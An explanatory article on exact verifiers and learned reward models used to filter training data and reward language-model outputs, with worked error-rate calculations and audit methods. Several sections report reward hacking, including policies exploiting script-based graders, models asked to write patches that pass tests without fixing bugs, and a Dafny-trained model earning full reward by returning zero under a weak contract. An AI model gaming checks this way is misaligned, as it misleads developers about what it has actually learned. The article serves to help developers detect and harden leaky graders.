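# Exact verifiers and learned reward models for filtering training data and grading outputs

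## What exact verifiers and learned graders are

A grader is whatever decides whether a language model's output is right, or how good it is, during training or testing. A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A training run produces far more text than people could grade by hand, so software has to do it. One run in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek, had 10,400 steps with 512 outputs each, or about 5.3 million outputs. Some software graders compute the verdict by comparing the output with an answer key or by running it, and others are models that have learned to judge.

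*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced a set of school math problems that includes this one: Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people, so how many does each person eat? The four batches make 96 cookies, so each person eats 6. An exact verifier can be a program that finds a solution's final number and outputs 1 if it matches the 6 in the answer key and 0 if it doesn't. A learned grader can be a separate language model that takes the problem and the whole solution as input and outputs a probability that the solution is correct, such as 0.93.

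The two marks can differ. A solution that just adds 4 and 2 also ends in 6, so the program gives it full marks. A model that can partly distinguish sound reasoning from unsound might give it a low score. The same model might give a high score to a fluent solution that ends in the wrong answer, 8.

### Programs that check

A programmatic checker is a program with no learned part that accepts or rejects an output. Most checkers compare the output with a reference, meaning an answer key, a test suite or a formal statement. Gupta and Joshi (2026) separate two kinds in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies. An answer checker extracts the final answer, puts it into a standard form and tests whether it equals the reference, using string rules, a numeric tolerance or symbolic algebra. An execution-based checker runs the output. It may test a program with unit tests (small cases with known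 results) or pass a proof to Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

Some checkers test only the format of an output. The training in *DeepSeek-R1* added a format reward for placing the reasoning between designated tags, and gave it the same weight as the accuracy reward. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward methods, calls both accuracy and format rewards "rule-based rewards" and notes that other authors call them "verifiable rewards".

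An exact verifier is a program that judges every output of the intended task correctly. One example is a program that checks a finished sudoku grid against the clues and the rules, which together define the whole task. Many checkers that people call exact only come close to this. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem that asks for the probability that exactly four of seven islands hold treasure, when each has a one-in-five chance. The answer is 448/15625. An exact-match checker rejected a model's answer of 0.028672, which is the same number, because the answer key held a fraction. A checker that compares numerical values accepts it.

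Whether a checker is exact depends on the task as much as on the code. The solution that added 4 and 2 illustrates the specification gap, the difference between what a checker tests and what the task's designer wanted. Better software would not have helped. Comparing an answer with the key is close to exact if the designer wants only the right number, but it lets bad work through if the designer wants valid reasoning. Lean also has a specification gap. Gupta and Joshi point out that it certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, but someone still has to make sure that the statement expresses the intended problem.

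### Models that judge

A learned grader is any trained model that scores outputs. The cookie example used a trained verifier model, which learns from solutions labeled correct or incorrect. A process reward model scores each step of a solution. A judge is a language model prompted to grade an output. The prompt may contain a reference, a rubric (a list of written criteria that the judge marks one by one), or neither.

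A reward model, in the narrower sense, learns from preferences. It is usually trained on pairs of outputs to the same prompt, with the better one marked, and learns to score the preferred output higher. The preferences may come from people or from another model. For its helpfulness reward model, DeepSeek had its earlier model DeepSeek-V3 compare two responses to each query four times, in random order to offset any position bias. The developers averaged the four verdicts, kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 1, and kept the chosen and rejected responses comparable in length so that length alone would not earn a high score. That left 66,000 pairs. A separate safety model was trained on 106,000 prompts with responses individually labelled safe or unsafe.

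A learned grader is still a learned model when it has a reference answer to compare against. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a reward model used in two ways. When a question has a known but free-form answer, the model judges whether the response matches it. For creative writing, which has no reference answer, the model scores the response given only the question. In both cases a neural network produces the verdict, which can be wrong in ways that nobody specified. The literature often uses "verifier" for both programs and models, so interpreting a claim about "verifiers" requires checking which kind was used.

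### What the verdicts are for

Developers use graders in three ways. They use them to filter training examples, so that a model learns from outputs the grader has accepted. They use them to reward outputs during reinforcement learning, in which a model, called the policy, produces outputs and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. They also use them to grade finished outputs, either to report how good a model is or to pick the best of several answers.

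Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is the simplest way to train a model on a grader's verdicts. The developer samples many outputs from the model, discards those the grader rejects, and trains the model to imitate the rest, as it would examples written by people. All accepted outputs count equally. In the basic version, all the samples come from the starting model. An online version draws new samples from the model as it changes. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) compared the two versions on a model with 1.3 billion parameters. They performed similarly early in training, but the online version was well ahead later, when the model had moved away from its starting point. In both versions, the model is trained to imitate any wrong output that the grader accepts.

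Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, learns from the rejected outputs as well. For each prompt the policy produces a group of G outputs. The grader gives each output a reward r, and the method converts the rewards into advantages:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here *μ* is the mean of the group's G rewards and *σ* is their standard deviation. Every token of output *i* gets that output's advantage. Training raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. A clipping rule limits how much a single update can gain from moving the probabilities, and a penalty discourages the policy from drifting far from a reference copy.

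Suppose the group has 16 outputs, the size that DeepSeek used, and the grader accepts four of them, giving those a reward of 1 and the rest 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433, so each accepted output has an advantage of +1.73 and each rejected one −0.58. If only one output passes, its advantage is +3.87, so a rare success is reinforced much more strongly than a common one. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean and the policy learns nothing from the rewards. This is the problem with a never-solved task, one on which the grader accepts none of the model's sampled outputs.

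The formula does not depend on where the rewards come from. *DeepSeekMath* used GRPO with a learned reward model and 64 outputs per question, and *DeepSeek-R1* used it with rule-based rewards. Gupta and Joshi note that the method amplifies whatever the grader accepts, including false positives.

### Counting a grader's errors

A false positive is a wrong output that the grader accepts. In an example from Cai and colleagues, a model was asked to compute 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100, which equals −50. The model copied the sum incorrectly and then printed empty answer boxes repeatedly, but a language-model judge accepted the result. A false negative is a correct output that the grader rejects, such as 0.028672 in the islands problem.

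The false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that the grader accepts, and the false-negative rate is the share of correct outputs that it rejects. Precision is the share of accepted outputs that are correct. Youden's index J is the acceptance rate among correct outputs minus the acceptance rate among wrong ones, which equals 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. A perfect grader has a J of 1, and a grader that accepts correct and wrong outputs at the same rate has a J of 0.

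The table applies three graders to the same 1,000 answers, of which 300 are correct and 700 wrong.

| Grader | False-negative rate | False-positive rate | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Precision | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule checker (illustrative rates) | 10% | 0% | 270 | 0 | 100% | 0.90 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model (measured rates) | 39.2% | 2.0% | 182 | 14 | 93% | 0.59 |
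| Lenient judge (illustrative rates) | 16% | 34% | 252 | 238 | 51% | 0.50 |

The first row is rounded from Gupta and Joshi's result for mathematics, where rule checkers accepted an average of 86 to 93% of correct answers with a precision of at least 0.99. At a precision of exactly 0.99, about three wrong answers would slip in among the 270. The rates for AceMath-7B-RM also come from their survey. The original measurement used artificially corrupted solutions as wrong answers, so the model may do worse on natural mistakes.

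The reward model and the lenient judge have similar J values, but they suit different work. Almost half of the answers the judge accepts are wrong, so they would make a poor training set. The reward model rejects two in five correct answers, but fairly few of the answers it accepts are wrong. Precision also depends on how hard the problems are. If only 50 of the 1,000 answers were correct, the same error rates would give the reward model a precision of about 62% and the judge about 12%, but J would not change. Precision measured on easy problems is therefore a poor guide to how a filter will do on hard ones.

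Published error rates aren't always directly comparable, because authors divide by different totals. On MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 mathematics problems, Cai and colleagues counted 52 false negatives and no false positives for a rule checker, and 81 false negatives and 168 false positives for a language-model judge. They report the judge's errors as marginal rates of 16.2% and 33.6%, meaning shares of all 500 answers. Gupta and Joshi repeat the percentages without that label, so a reader could easily mistake them for the rates defined above, and the judge would then appear to match the third row of the table.

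It was a good deal worse. If *c* of the 500 answers were correct, the judge's false-negative rate was 81/*c* and its false-positive rate 168/(500 − *c*), so

$$J = 1 - \frac{81}{c} - \frac{168}{500 - c}$$

This expression peaks at about 0.04, when *c* is near 205, so the judge barely separated right from wrong on these outputs, regardless of how many answers were correct. The outputs came from a base model, which has had no further training to follow instructions. At least some were as malformed as the row of empty boxes, and judges may do much better on cleaner text.

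### From school mathematics to DeepSeek-R1

Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI used both kinds of grader together. They trained a version of GPT-3 for two passes over 7,500 school problems, sampled 100 solutions to each problem, and labelled every solution by comparing its final answer with the answer key. They then trained a separate verifier on those labels. For each new problem, they generated 100 solutions with the GPT-3 model and, without an answer key, chose the one the verifier scored highest. This improved results about as much as using a model thirty times larger would have.

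The authors acknowledged that some solutions reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, so the verifier's training labels included the checker's false positives. They also found that a large generator with a small verifier did better than a small generator with a large verifier. They took this to suggest that the verifier often relied on fairly coarse heuristics rather than checking the work thoroughly.

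Preference reward models came into wide use through reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method developers used to shape chat assistants. Helpfulness and tone have no answer key, so developers scored responses with a model of people's preferences. In 2024, Tülu 3, an openly published recipe for training language models after pretraining, replaced the reward model with a programmatic check for tasks with checkable answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, it also introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

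DeepSeek moved the same way over about a year. In *DeepSeekMath*, published in February 2024, GRPO with a learned reward model outperformed online rejection-sampling fine-tuning with a rule. Both the grader and the algorithm differed, so the comparison cannot show that the learned grader was better. The reward model had also learned from labels that the rule produced. In December, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* recommended rules wherever possible because they are "resistant to manipulation or exploitation".

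In January 2025, *DeepSeek-R1* gave two reasons for not using neural reward models on reasoning tasks. The developers had observed that these models are prone to reward hacking during large-scale reinforcement learning, meaning the policy finds outputs that score well without being good. Retraining the reward model to keep up would also take a lot of computing and complicate the pipeline. The paper's first model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, was trained with only rule-based rewards, and its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

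The rules did not cover everything the company wanted. R1-Zero's text was hard to read and mixed languages, and its training had done little to improve its writing or its answers to open-ended questions. The company therefore trained the final model with a further stage of reinforcement learning, which used rules to grade reasoning and the helpfulness and safety reward models to grade responses to general requests. Only the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps used the preference rewards, because the developers found that using them for more steps may lead to reward hacking.

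## Deciding whether a task has an exact verifier, and testing it

A developer can usually choose between rules and learned graders for a new task by answering five questions in order.

A task has an exact verifier if a program can determine whether an answer is correct, as it can for a finished sudoku grid but not for the tact of a condolence letter. The program doesn't have to be able to do the task itself. For example, it's easy to check that a proposed delivery route visits all 50 towns and stays under a distance limit, even though finding a short one is hard.

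To find out whether a check covers the whole task or only a proxy for it, the developer can list what a correct output must do and what the checker tests, then compare the two lists. Any difference is the specification gap. Gupta and Joshi describe a benchmark in which models must work out a general rule from examples, but the checker tests only the labels that the rule should predict. After reinforcement learning, one model satisfied the checker on up to 74% of the hard tasks without working out a rule.

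Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a checker tends to reject correct outputs or accept wrong ones depends more on what it tests and who wrote it than on what kind of software it is. For example, rules that match answers mostly reject correct outputs, but rules that test a proxy tend to accept wrong ones.

A checker is less reliable if the model being trained can alter or game it. A model that runs code may be able to read or change the tests if they are in the same environment. Even if it can't reach them, reinforcement learning rewards any wrong output that passes. In one set of tool-use tasks that Gupta and Joshi cite, exploit rates against script-based graders ranged from 0% to 22.3% across 13 frontier models. Hardening the environments cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing task success.

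Developers can't find all of these faults in advance. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning from collective rewards, describes audits before and during a training run. Over the run, the developers merged 305 fixes across 114 repositories of training environments. Some environments exposed the answer to the model. Others contained tasks with empty problem statements, and one collection lacked the reference programs that 982 of its tasks needed.

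Checking every output can take a lot of processor time. The DeepSeek-R1 run mentioned earlier produced about 5.3 million outputs. At one second per check, grading them would take 61 days of processor time, or under five hours on 320 processor cores. A test suite that ran for five minutes per output would take about 50 years of processor time. Building and maintaining the checks also takes engineers' time. Rajan (2026) notes in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* that the maintainers of the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks.

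The answers place a task in one of three categories. A task has an exact verifier if a program can compute the truth, the check covers the whole task, the policy can't tamper with it, and the developer can fix every error that testing finds. It has a partial checker if a program can establish only some of what matters, or if known errors remain. If a program can establish almost nothing that matters, the developer has only a learned grader. Cost doesn't change the category, but the developer may have to run an expensive check on only a sample of outputs and use something cheaper on the rest.

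The table applies the questions to seven kinds of task. The costs are rough orders of magnitude.

| Task | What a program can compute | What the check can miss | Likelier error | Exposure to the policy | Cost per check | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated puzzles | Whether the answer obeys the rules | Bugs in the generator or the answer key | Either | Low if the scorer runs separately | Milliseconds | Exact verifier, after testing |
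| Formal proofs | Whether the proof establishes the formal statement | Whether the statement says what its author meant | Accepts proofs of the wrong statement | Low with strict settings and a current version | Seconds to minutes | Exact for the formal statement, partial for the original problem |
| Mathematical answers with a key | Whether the final answer equals the key | Faulty reasoning, errors in the key | Rejects unfamiliar notation | Lucky guesses pass | Milliseconds to seconds | Close to exact if only the answer matters, otherwise partial |
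| Code with tests | Whether the program behaves correctly on the tested inputs | Behavior on all other inputs | Accepts wrong programs | High if the code can reach the tests | Seconds to minutes | Partial checker |
| Agent tasks judged by final database state | Whether the records match the required ones | What the agent said or did along the way | Either | High if the agent has broad permissions | A fresh environment for each run | Partial checker, unless the end state is the whole task |
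| Format constraints | Whether the output meets the constraint | Whether the content is any good | Few errors if the rule is precise | Easy to satisfy with poor content | Milliseconds | Exact for the constraint, partial for the response |
| Open-ended writing | Length, spelling and other surface features | Almost everything that matters | Judges lean toward accepting | High | One or more model calls | Learned grader alone |

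Suppose an agent has to refund a customer's order and is graded on the final state of the database. Comparing database records can confirm that the right order now has a refund, but not that the agent checked the customer's identity first or told the customer the right amount. If the task allows several end states and the developer stored only one, the comparison will also reject the others. Similarly, a word counter can fully check whether a summary meets a 200-word limit, but that limit is only a small part of the summarization task.

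Partial checkers often work alongside a learned grader. In *CheckerBench*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to write programs that scan software for a particular kind of security defect. The grading system rebuilds each submission and runs it on vulnerable and repaired versions of the same software. A language-model judge then assesses, among other things, whether the program captures the defect's meaning. Averaged over 21 combinations of model and agent software, 78% of submissions built successfully but only 32% passed every stage. A check that stopped at the build would therefore have accepted more than twice as many submissions.

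### How answer checkers fail

The choice of checker makes a large difference even for mathematical answers with a key, which look like the easiest case after puzzles. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) applied 43 kinds of change to 4,990 reference answers. Some changes, such as adding a period at the end, preserve the meaning by construction, so any rejection is a false negative and nobody has to judge it. Others, such as adding one to a number, change the meaning, so any acceptance is a false positive. Xin ran four checker configurations on the results and collected 307,420 verdicts.

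| Configuration | Returned a verdict on equivalent rewrites | Accepted equivalent rewrites | Accepted answers that were off by one |
|---|---|---|---|
| String rules descended from DeepSeekMath | 100% | 95.2% | 0% |
| Cascade of string, numeric and symbolic comparison | 87.3% | 87.3% | 16.0% |
| Math-Verify library, default LaTeX setting | 100% | 79.9% | 0% |
| Math-Verify library, plain-expression setting | 100% | 53.8% | 0% |

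Math-Verify is an open-source library from Hugging Face. The two Math-Verify settings disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs, so a paper that names the library but not the setting doesn't give readers enough information to reproduce its scores.

The cascade never rejected an equivalent rewrite when it returned a verdict, but it crashed on the others or failed to parse them. Xin counts these failures separately from rejections because a checker that crashes on every wrong answer would otherwise appear to have a false-positive rate of zero.

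All of the cascade's false positives occurred because it accepted numbers within one part in 10,000 of the key, such as 10,001 for a key of 10,000. It accepted all 206 off-by-one answers for keys of 10,000 or more and none of the 1,081 for smaller keys. The average of 16% doesn't show this difference. A developer who tested the cascade only on school problems with small answers would have missed the error.

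The acceptance rates don't estimate how often these checkers reject a real model's correct answers, because models don't produce the rewrites in the proportions Xin used. For instance, changes to whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures under Math-Verify's default setting, but they also made up about half of the rewrites. That setting rejected them at about the same rate as rewrites involving sets (37.2% and 37.5%). Xin also added 2,000 synthetic answers to represent rare forms. Without them, acceptance ranged from 57.5% to 88.3%.

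Rule checkers also reject many correct answers when they grade real outputs. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 responses that a rule checker had rejected, which found that 38.5% were correct. They also report that rule checkers accepted only 35% to 58% of correct answers to general science questions, compared with the 86% to 93% given earlier for mathematics. Scientific answers more often include units, names and short phrases, which are harder for a program to match, so a developer needs to audit a checker again when moving it to another subject, even if it works well in mathematics.

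### How test suites fail

A test suite checks a program only on the inputs the suite includes. MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises, has about three tests per exercise, while an extended version, MBPP+, has about 105. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small models with the original tests as the reward, then examined every rewarded program that failed the extended tests.

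The main model produced 2,821 of these programs. Under written rules with human adjudication, 47.6% were wrong, with a 95% interval of 36% to 61%. For two other model families, the shares were 45% and 63%. An audit needs a better source of truth than a second checker, because the remaining failures didn't establish a bug. Counting every program that failed the larger suite as a false positive would have given about twice the true number for the main model.

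Zhang also found a way to locate the weak tests before training, using little compute, by sampling 16 programs per exercise from the untrained model and recording which ones pass the original tests but fail the extended ones. The exercises this picked out were largely the ones that later produced false positives in training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. The models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and trained for 400 steps, so larger models might find weaknesses that this method misses.

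Test suites for larger software projects have the same weakness. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark that gives a model a real bug report and tests whether its patch fixes the bug. Rajan had language models try to write patches that pass the tests without fixing the bug, then ran each passing patch and the project's own fix to compare their behavior. When Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the patches, the tests for 11 of 49 tasks (22.4%) accepted a patch that behaved differently from the project's fix. When the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote them, the average over three runs was 57.8%. The rate depends on the model writing the patches as well as on the tests, so a developer who quotes it should name the model.

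Gupta and Joshi give a figure of 28.5% from an earlier version of Rajan's paper. In the later version, three of the tasks that had seemed to accept wrong patches turned out to pass only with the reference fix, which leaves 11 of 49. The sample is small, so the 95% interval is wide, from 13% to 36%. The tasks also came from the start of the dataset and covered only two software projects.

A patch that behaves differently from the reference can still be correct, since the two may differ only in a case that the bug report didn't describe. In 8.2% of tasks for the older attacker and 21.8% for the newer one, the patch differed from the reference on an input that the bug report did describe.

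These rates come from models that were asked to look for weaknesses. Rajan also examined ordinary training data, in which the models had been trying to fix the bug. Of 873 accepted solutions from one public training set, 19.4% behaved differently from the reference on a case in the bug report. A language-model reviewer judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong, and the share ranged from 6.4% to 10.5% depending on how Rajan combined the reviews. A second training set gave 5.4%. No person labeled these cases, so the figures are less certain than those based on execution alone. They are still the better guide for filtering existing data. The attack rates are closer to what a policy might find after long reinforcement learning.

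Tests can also be too narrow and reject correct programs, the error OpenAI found in its audit of hard SWE-bench Verified tasks. Adding tests can make this worse. When Rajan had a language model write tests to block the wrong patches, 61.9% of the new tests failed on the reference patch.

### What a proof leaves unproved

A proof covers every case of its statement, so a proof checker leaves no inputs untested, and any specification gap is in the statement itself. In Lean, the trusted core that checks proofs is called the kernel. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, audited five collections of Lean problems to find how often the statements were faulty.

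Some faults come from Lean's conventions, which can give a statement that looks like ordinary arithmetic a different meaning. Subtraction on natural numbers never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and division by zero also gives 0. The statement that (a − b) + b always equals a is therefore false for natural numbers in Lean, because (2 − 3) + 3 equals 3. Other faulty statements have contradictory assumptions. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a model can prove such a statement without doing the intended mathematics.

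The error can also be in the original problem, before its translation into Lean. One problem gives a formula for the integer solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy in terms of *x* and *u*, where *u* = y − 2x, but the two variables are swapped in the source. The pair x = 1, y = 4 solves the equation but doesn't fit the formula as printed, so no change to the Lean code could make the statement true.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automated checks on 13 versions of the five collections, about 10,000 problems in all, and got 4,833 warnings. The software proved that something was wrong in 398 of these cases, for example by finding a counterexample to the theorem. These totals aren't defect rates, because several versions contain the same problems and many warnings concern hazards that may turn out to be harmless. More than half of the 398 proven faults came from one collection, ProverBench.

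Faulty statements can lower or raise a model's score. The researchers corrected 20 problems that had proven faults. Two theorem-proving models had solved none of the originals, but solved three and two of the corrected versions. A statement weaker than the intended problem raises scores, and models' pass rates fell on one collection after other researchers repaired such statements. A benchmark can contain both kinds of fault, so a plausible overall score is no evidence that its statements are sound.

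The software around the kernel needs testing too. A bug in Lean versions before 4.20 let some incomplete proofs register as successes, and it affected at least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend that developers use patched versions, record the version used, and restrict the assumptions a proof may rely on. To catch formal statements that don't express the intended problem, they suggest having a language model flag suspicious statements and a person decide whether each is faulty. On their test set, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the labeled errors, but only 24% of its flags were correct.

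### A correct verifier with weak specifications

Formal checking of programs has the same gap, and one training run shows what happens when a policy learns from it. In the programming language Dafny, each function can have a contract that sets conditions on its inputs and result. A verifier tries to prove that the code satisfies the contract for every permitted input. Such a proof is a much stronger guarantee than passing tests.

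In the MIT master's thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write Dafny programs. The rewards came from the Dafny compiler and verifier, which the training run called about 200,000 times. The average reward on held-out problems rose from 0.022 to a best of 0.581. Programs that compiled but failed verification earned partial credit, so 0.581 doesn't mean the model solved 58% of the problems.

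Tan then read the model's outputs for five held-out problems, which had been logged throughout training. One problem asked for a calculation about packing cowbells, but its contract required only a non-negative result, so a program that always returned zero received full reward. In another problem, the contract included a helper function that already computed the answer, so the model did not need to write the algorithm itself.

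In both cases the verifier was right that the programs met their contracts, but the contracts didn't express the tasks. Checking the verifier's code would have found no bug, and the rising reward looked like progress. The five problems show that programs earned reward this way, but not how much of the reward came from it.

To remove such problems, Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 rate a larger collection of 2,334 Dafny tasks for difficulty, for how faithfully the contract expressed the task, and for how much of the solution it gave away. This meant that the exact verifier now depended on a learned grader for its specifications. The filter passed 1,149 tasks, including 196 of the 677 from the source used in the first run. Some of the others were rejected only because they were too easy, and the ratings were a model's opinion, but the number rejected suggests that poor contracts were common.

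Training on the filtered tasks was much harder. Held-out reward peaked at 0.247 and fell to 0.097 by the end. Tan had also changed the task mix and the output format, so the contracts can't account for the whole difference. The thesis's abstract reports a rise from 9.7% to 31.1% after filtering, but the 9.7% is the final reward of the 7-billion-parameter model with one attempt per problem, while the 31.1% is the share of problems that a 30-billion-parameter model solved within four attempts. The larger model had started at 5.4%.

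### Acceptance tests for generated puzzles

Generated puzzles can also have specification problems. One program writes the question and computes the answer, but its parts can be inconsistent with each other. In *Reasoning Core*, Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler (2026) built 50 puzzle generators and tested them throughout development, then applied the same audit to two existing collections. They confirmed serious defects in 13 of the 105 tasks in Reasoning Gym and in nine generators from SynLogic.

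One scorer in Reasoning Gym gave full credit to any answer that wasn't empty. A SynLogic generator made futoshiki puzzles, in which the player fills a grid with numbers that satisfy the inequality signs between cells. It filled the grid first and then drew each sign at random, regardless of the numbers beside it, so each sign had an even chance of contradicting the stored solution. With the default four signs, only one stored solution in 16 was expected to satisfy them all.

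Every generator in *Reasoning Core* must pass a short set of automatic tests. The prompt must contain text, the stored reference answer must receive full credit, the scorer must reject at least some unrelated answers, and malformed or empty answers must not crash it. The reference answer must also still pass after the software saves and reloads the puzzle's data. A checker that fails any of these tests is unfit for use, and they take almost no time to run. Sileo and colleagues say that passing them doesn't establish that a puzzle means what it should.

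To find faults, they had language models review the code and had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, attempt easy versions of each puzzle. A stronger model and then a person reviewed any answer that didn't receive full credit. They reproduced each confirmed fault in a minimal example and added a permanent test for it. Easy puzzles suit this purpose because when a model fails one, a fault in the puzzle is a likely cause. Answers that received full credit weren't reviewed, so this step could find wrongly rejected answers but not wrongly accepted ones, which a developer has to look for separately.

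### Running an audit

An audit can combine these methods. The developer first records the checker's version, settings and the software it runs on, since the Math-Verify results show how much difference a setting can make. The developer then runs the checker on outputs with known verdicts.

| Test output | Expected result | What a different result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The reference solution | Accept | A broken answer key, test or environment |
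| Equivalent rewrites of the reference | Accept | Matching rules that are too strict |
| Known-wrong outputs, including near misses | Reject | A loose tolerance or too few tests |
| Correct answers to other problems | Reject | A scorer that ignores the content |
| Malformed output | Reject without crashing | Poor error handling |
| Empty output | Reject | A default that awards credit |

If the checker crashes or times out, the policy should receive no credit, and the developer should count the failure separately from ordinary rejections. Correct outputs that crash the checker go unrewarded, so frequent crashes are themselves a defect.

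To estimate how often the checker errs in practice, the developer needs a sample of the outputs it will actually grade, rather than made-up cases, and a more reliable person or method to determine the correct grades. Where the program can run, running it is better than asking a judge. Rajan used a language-model judge to decide whether new tests blocked wrong patches. Of the judge's positive verdicts, 61 could be checked by running the code, and 30 of those were wrong.

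The developer should sample accepted and rejected outputs separately. If a checker accepts only 2% of outputs, a random sample of 100 will contain about two accepted ones, too few to estimate the false positives.

Suppose a checker grades 10,000 outputs and accepts 4,000. The developer examines 200 accepted outputs and finds four wrong, and examines 200 rejected outputs and finds 20 correct. Scaled up, that is about 80 wrong outputs among the 4,000 accepted and 600 correct outputs among the 6,000 rejected. There are then about 4,520 correct outputs in all and 5,480 wrong ones:

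$$\text{false-negative rate} = \frac{600}{4{,}520} \approx 13.3\%, \qquad \text{false-positive rate} = \frac{80}{5{,}480} \approx 1.5\%$$

Precision is 98%, and Youden's index is about 0.85. The 2% and 10% the developer observed are shares of accepted and rejected outputs, respectively, not error rates.

Each share needs a confidence interval. Xin uses the Wilson interval, a standard method that works well for proportions near zero. The interval is 0.8% to 5.0% for four errors in 200, and 6.6% to 14.9% for 20 in 200. The audit therefore hasn't ruled out that one in 20 accepted outputs is wrong.

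Finding no errors at all leaves some doubt too. If a share *p* of accepted outputs is wrong, the chance of seeing no errors in 100 independent samples is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. The largest share that would still produce a clean sample 5% of the time is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/100} \approx 0.0295$$

If 100 samples contain no errors, the true error share could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. If a policy produced 5.3 million outputs and the checker accepted half of them, a 3% error share would mean rewarding about 80,000 wrong outputs. The upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size, so a developer needs about 300 error-free samples to get below 1% and 3,000 to get below 0.1%. Xin found no failures in 573 rewrites of one type and gives an upper limit of 0.7%. This is higher than the approximation's 0.5% because Xin's limit comes from a Wilson interval, which also reserves some of its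 5% error allowance for the lower end.

The calculation assumes independent samples. Answers to the same problem often fail for the same reason, and Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between checker failures within groups of eight answers. If errors in an audit were that strongly correlated, 100 outputs drawn in groups of eight would carry about as much information as 21 independent ones, and finding no errors would still be consistent with an error share of up to about 13%. Sampling one output per problem avoids this correlation.

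An audit also measures a verifier's errors only on the outputs it includes. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training, because the outputs change as the policy learns. They cite one verifier without reference answers whose rejection rate for wrong outputs fell from 68% to 17% as the models producing them got stronger. It is still a hypothesis that verifiers with reference answers decline in the same way. The developers in *Avalon-M1* audited their environments using the policy's outputs throughout training.

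## Filtering training examples with a verifier

Once an audit has estimated a checker's error rates, a developer can work out how clean the filtered training set will be, and then test whether filtering improves the trained model.

### The procedure

In practice, rejection-sampling fine-tuning has six steps.

1. Choose prompts. The developer collects problems that the checker can grade and removes any that overlap with the test benchmarks.
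2. Sample several outputs per prompt, from the model itself or from a stronger "teacher" model. Developers call training on a teacher's outputs distillation.
3. Run the checker on every output and discard those it rejects.
4. Remove duplicates and near-copies.
5. Cap the number of outputs kept per prompt, because easy problems yield many accepted outputs and would otherwise crowd out hard ones.
6. Train the model to imitate the remaining outputs.

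In *OpenCodeReasoning*, Ahmad, Narenthiran and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek-R1 write 736,712 Python solutions to 28,904 distinct programming-contest questions, about 25 per question. To check for overlap with their benchmarks, they compared each question with the most similar benchmark question, had two language models judge the close pairs, and read the 90 doubtful pairs themselves.

A developer with a fixed sampling budget can sample a few outputs for each of many prompts or many outputs for each of a few prompts. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on mathematics problems with four models. Training on the correct solutions from 128 samples for each of 500 problems gave nearly the same scores as training on those from four samples for each of 16,000 problems.

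For training agents, new environments may help more than extra tasks or solutions in existing ones. *Terminal-Universe* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of doubling a training set of 17,558 command-line tasks. Adding new software environments raised the score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of such tasks, from 53.2% to 56.0%. Adding a second task per environment or a second solution per task raised it only to about 54%. However, scores varied by 2.4 to 4.1 points between runs, so the difference could be noise.

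### How many of the kept examples are correct

Let *c* be the share of samples that are correct, *α* the checker's false-positive rate and *β* its false-negative rate. The checker accepts a share 1 − β of the correct samples and a share α of the wrong ones, so the precision of the kept set is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{c(1-\beta)}{c(1-\beta) + (1-c)\alpha}$$

If 300 of 1,000 samples are correct, a test suite with a 5% false positive rate and a 2% false negative rate accepts 294 of them and 35 of the 700 wrong ones, so 89% of the kept samples are correct. If only 50 are correct, the suite accepts 49 of them and about 47 of the 950 wrong ones, so 51% of the kept samples are correct.

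| Share of samples correct | Test suite (5% false positives) | Stricter suite (0.5% false positives) | Lenient judge from the earlier table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 97% | 99.7% | 79% |
| 30% | 89% | 99% | 51% |
| 5% | 51% | 91% | 12% |
| 1% | 17% | 66% | 2% |

Both suites in the table have a 2% false-negative rate. Filtering works worst on the hardest problems, where the model has the most to learn. If only 5% of samples are correct, this developer would need a false-positive rate below 0.6% to keep the filtered set 90% correct.

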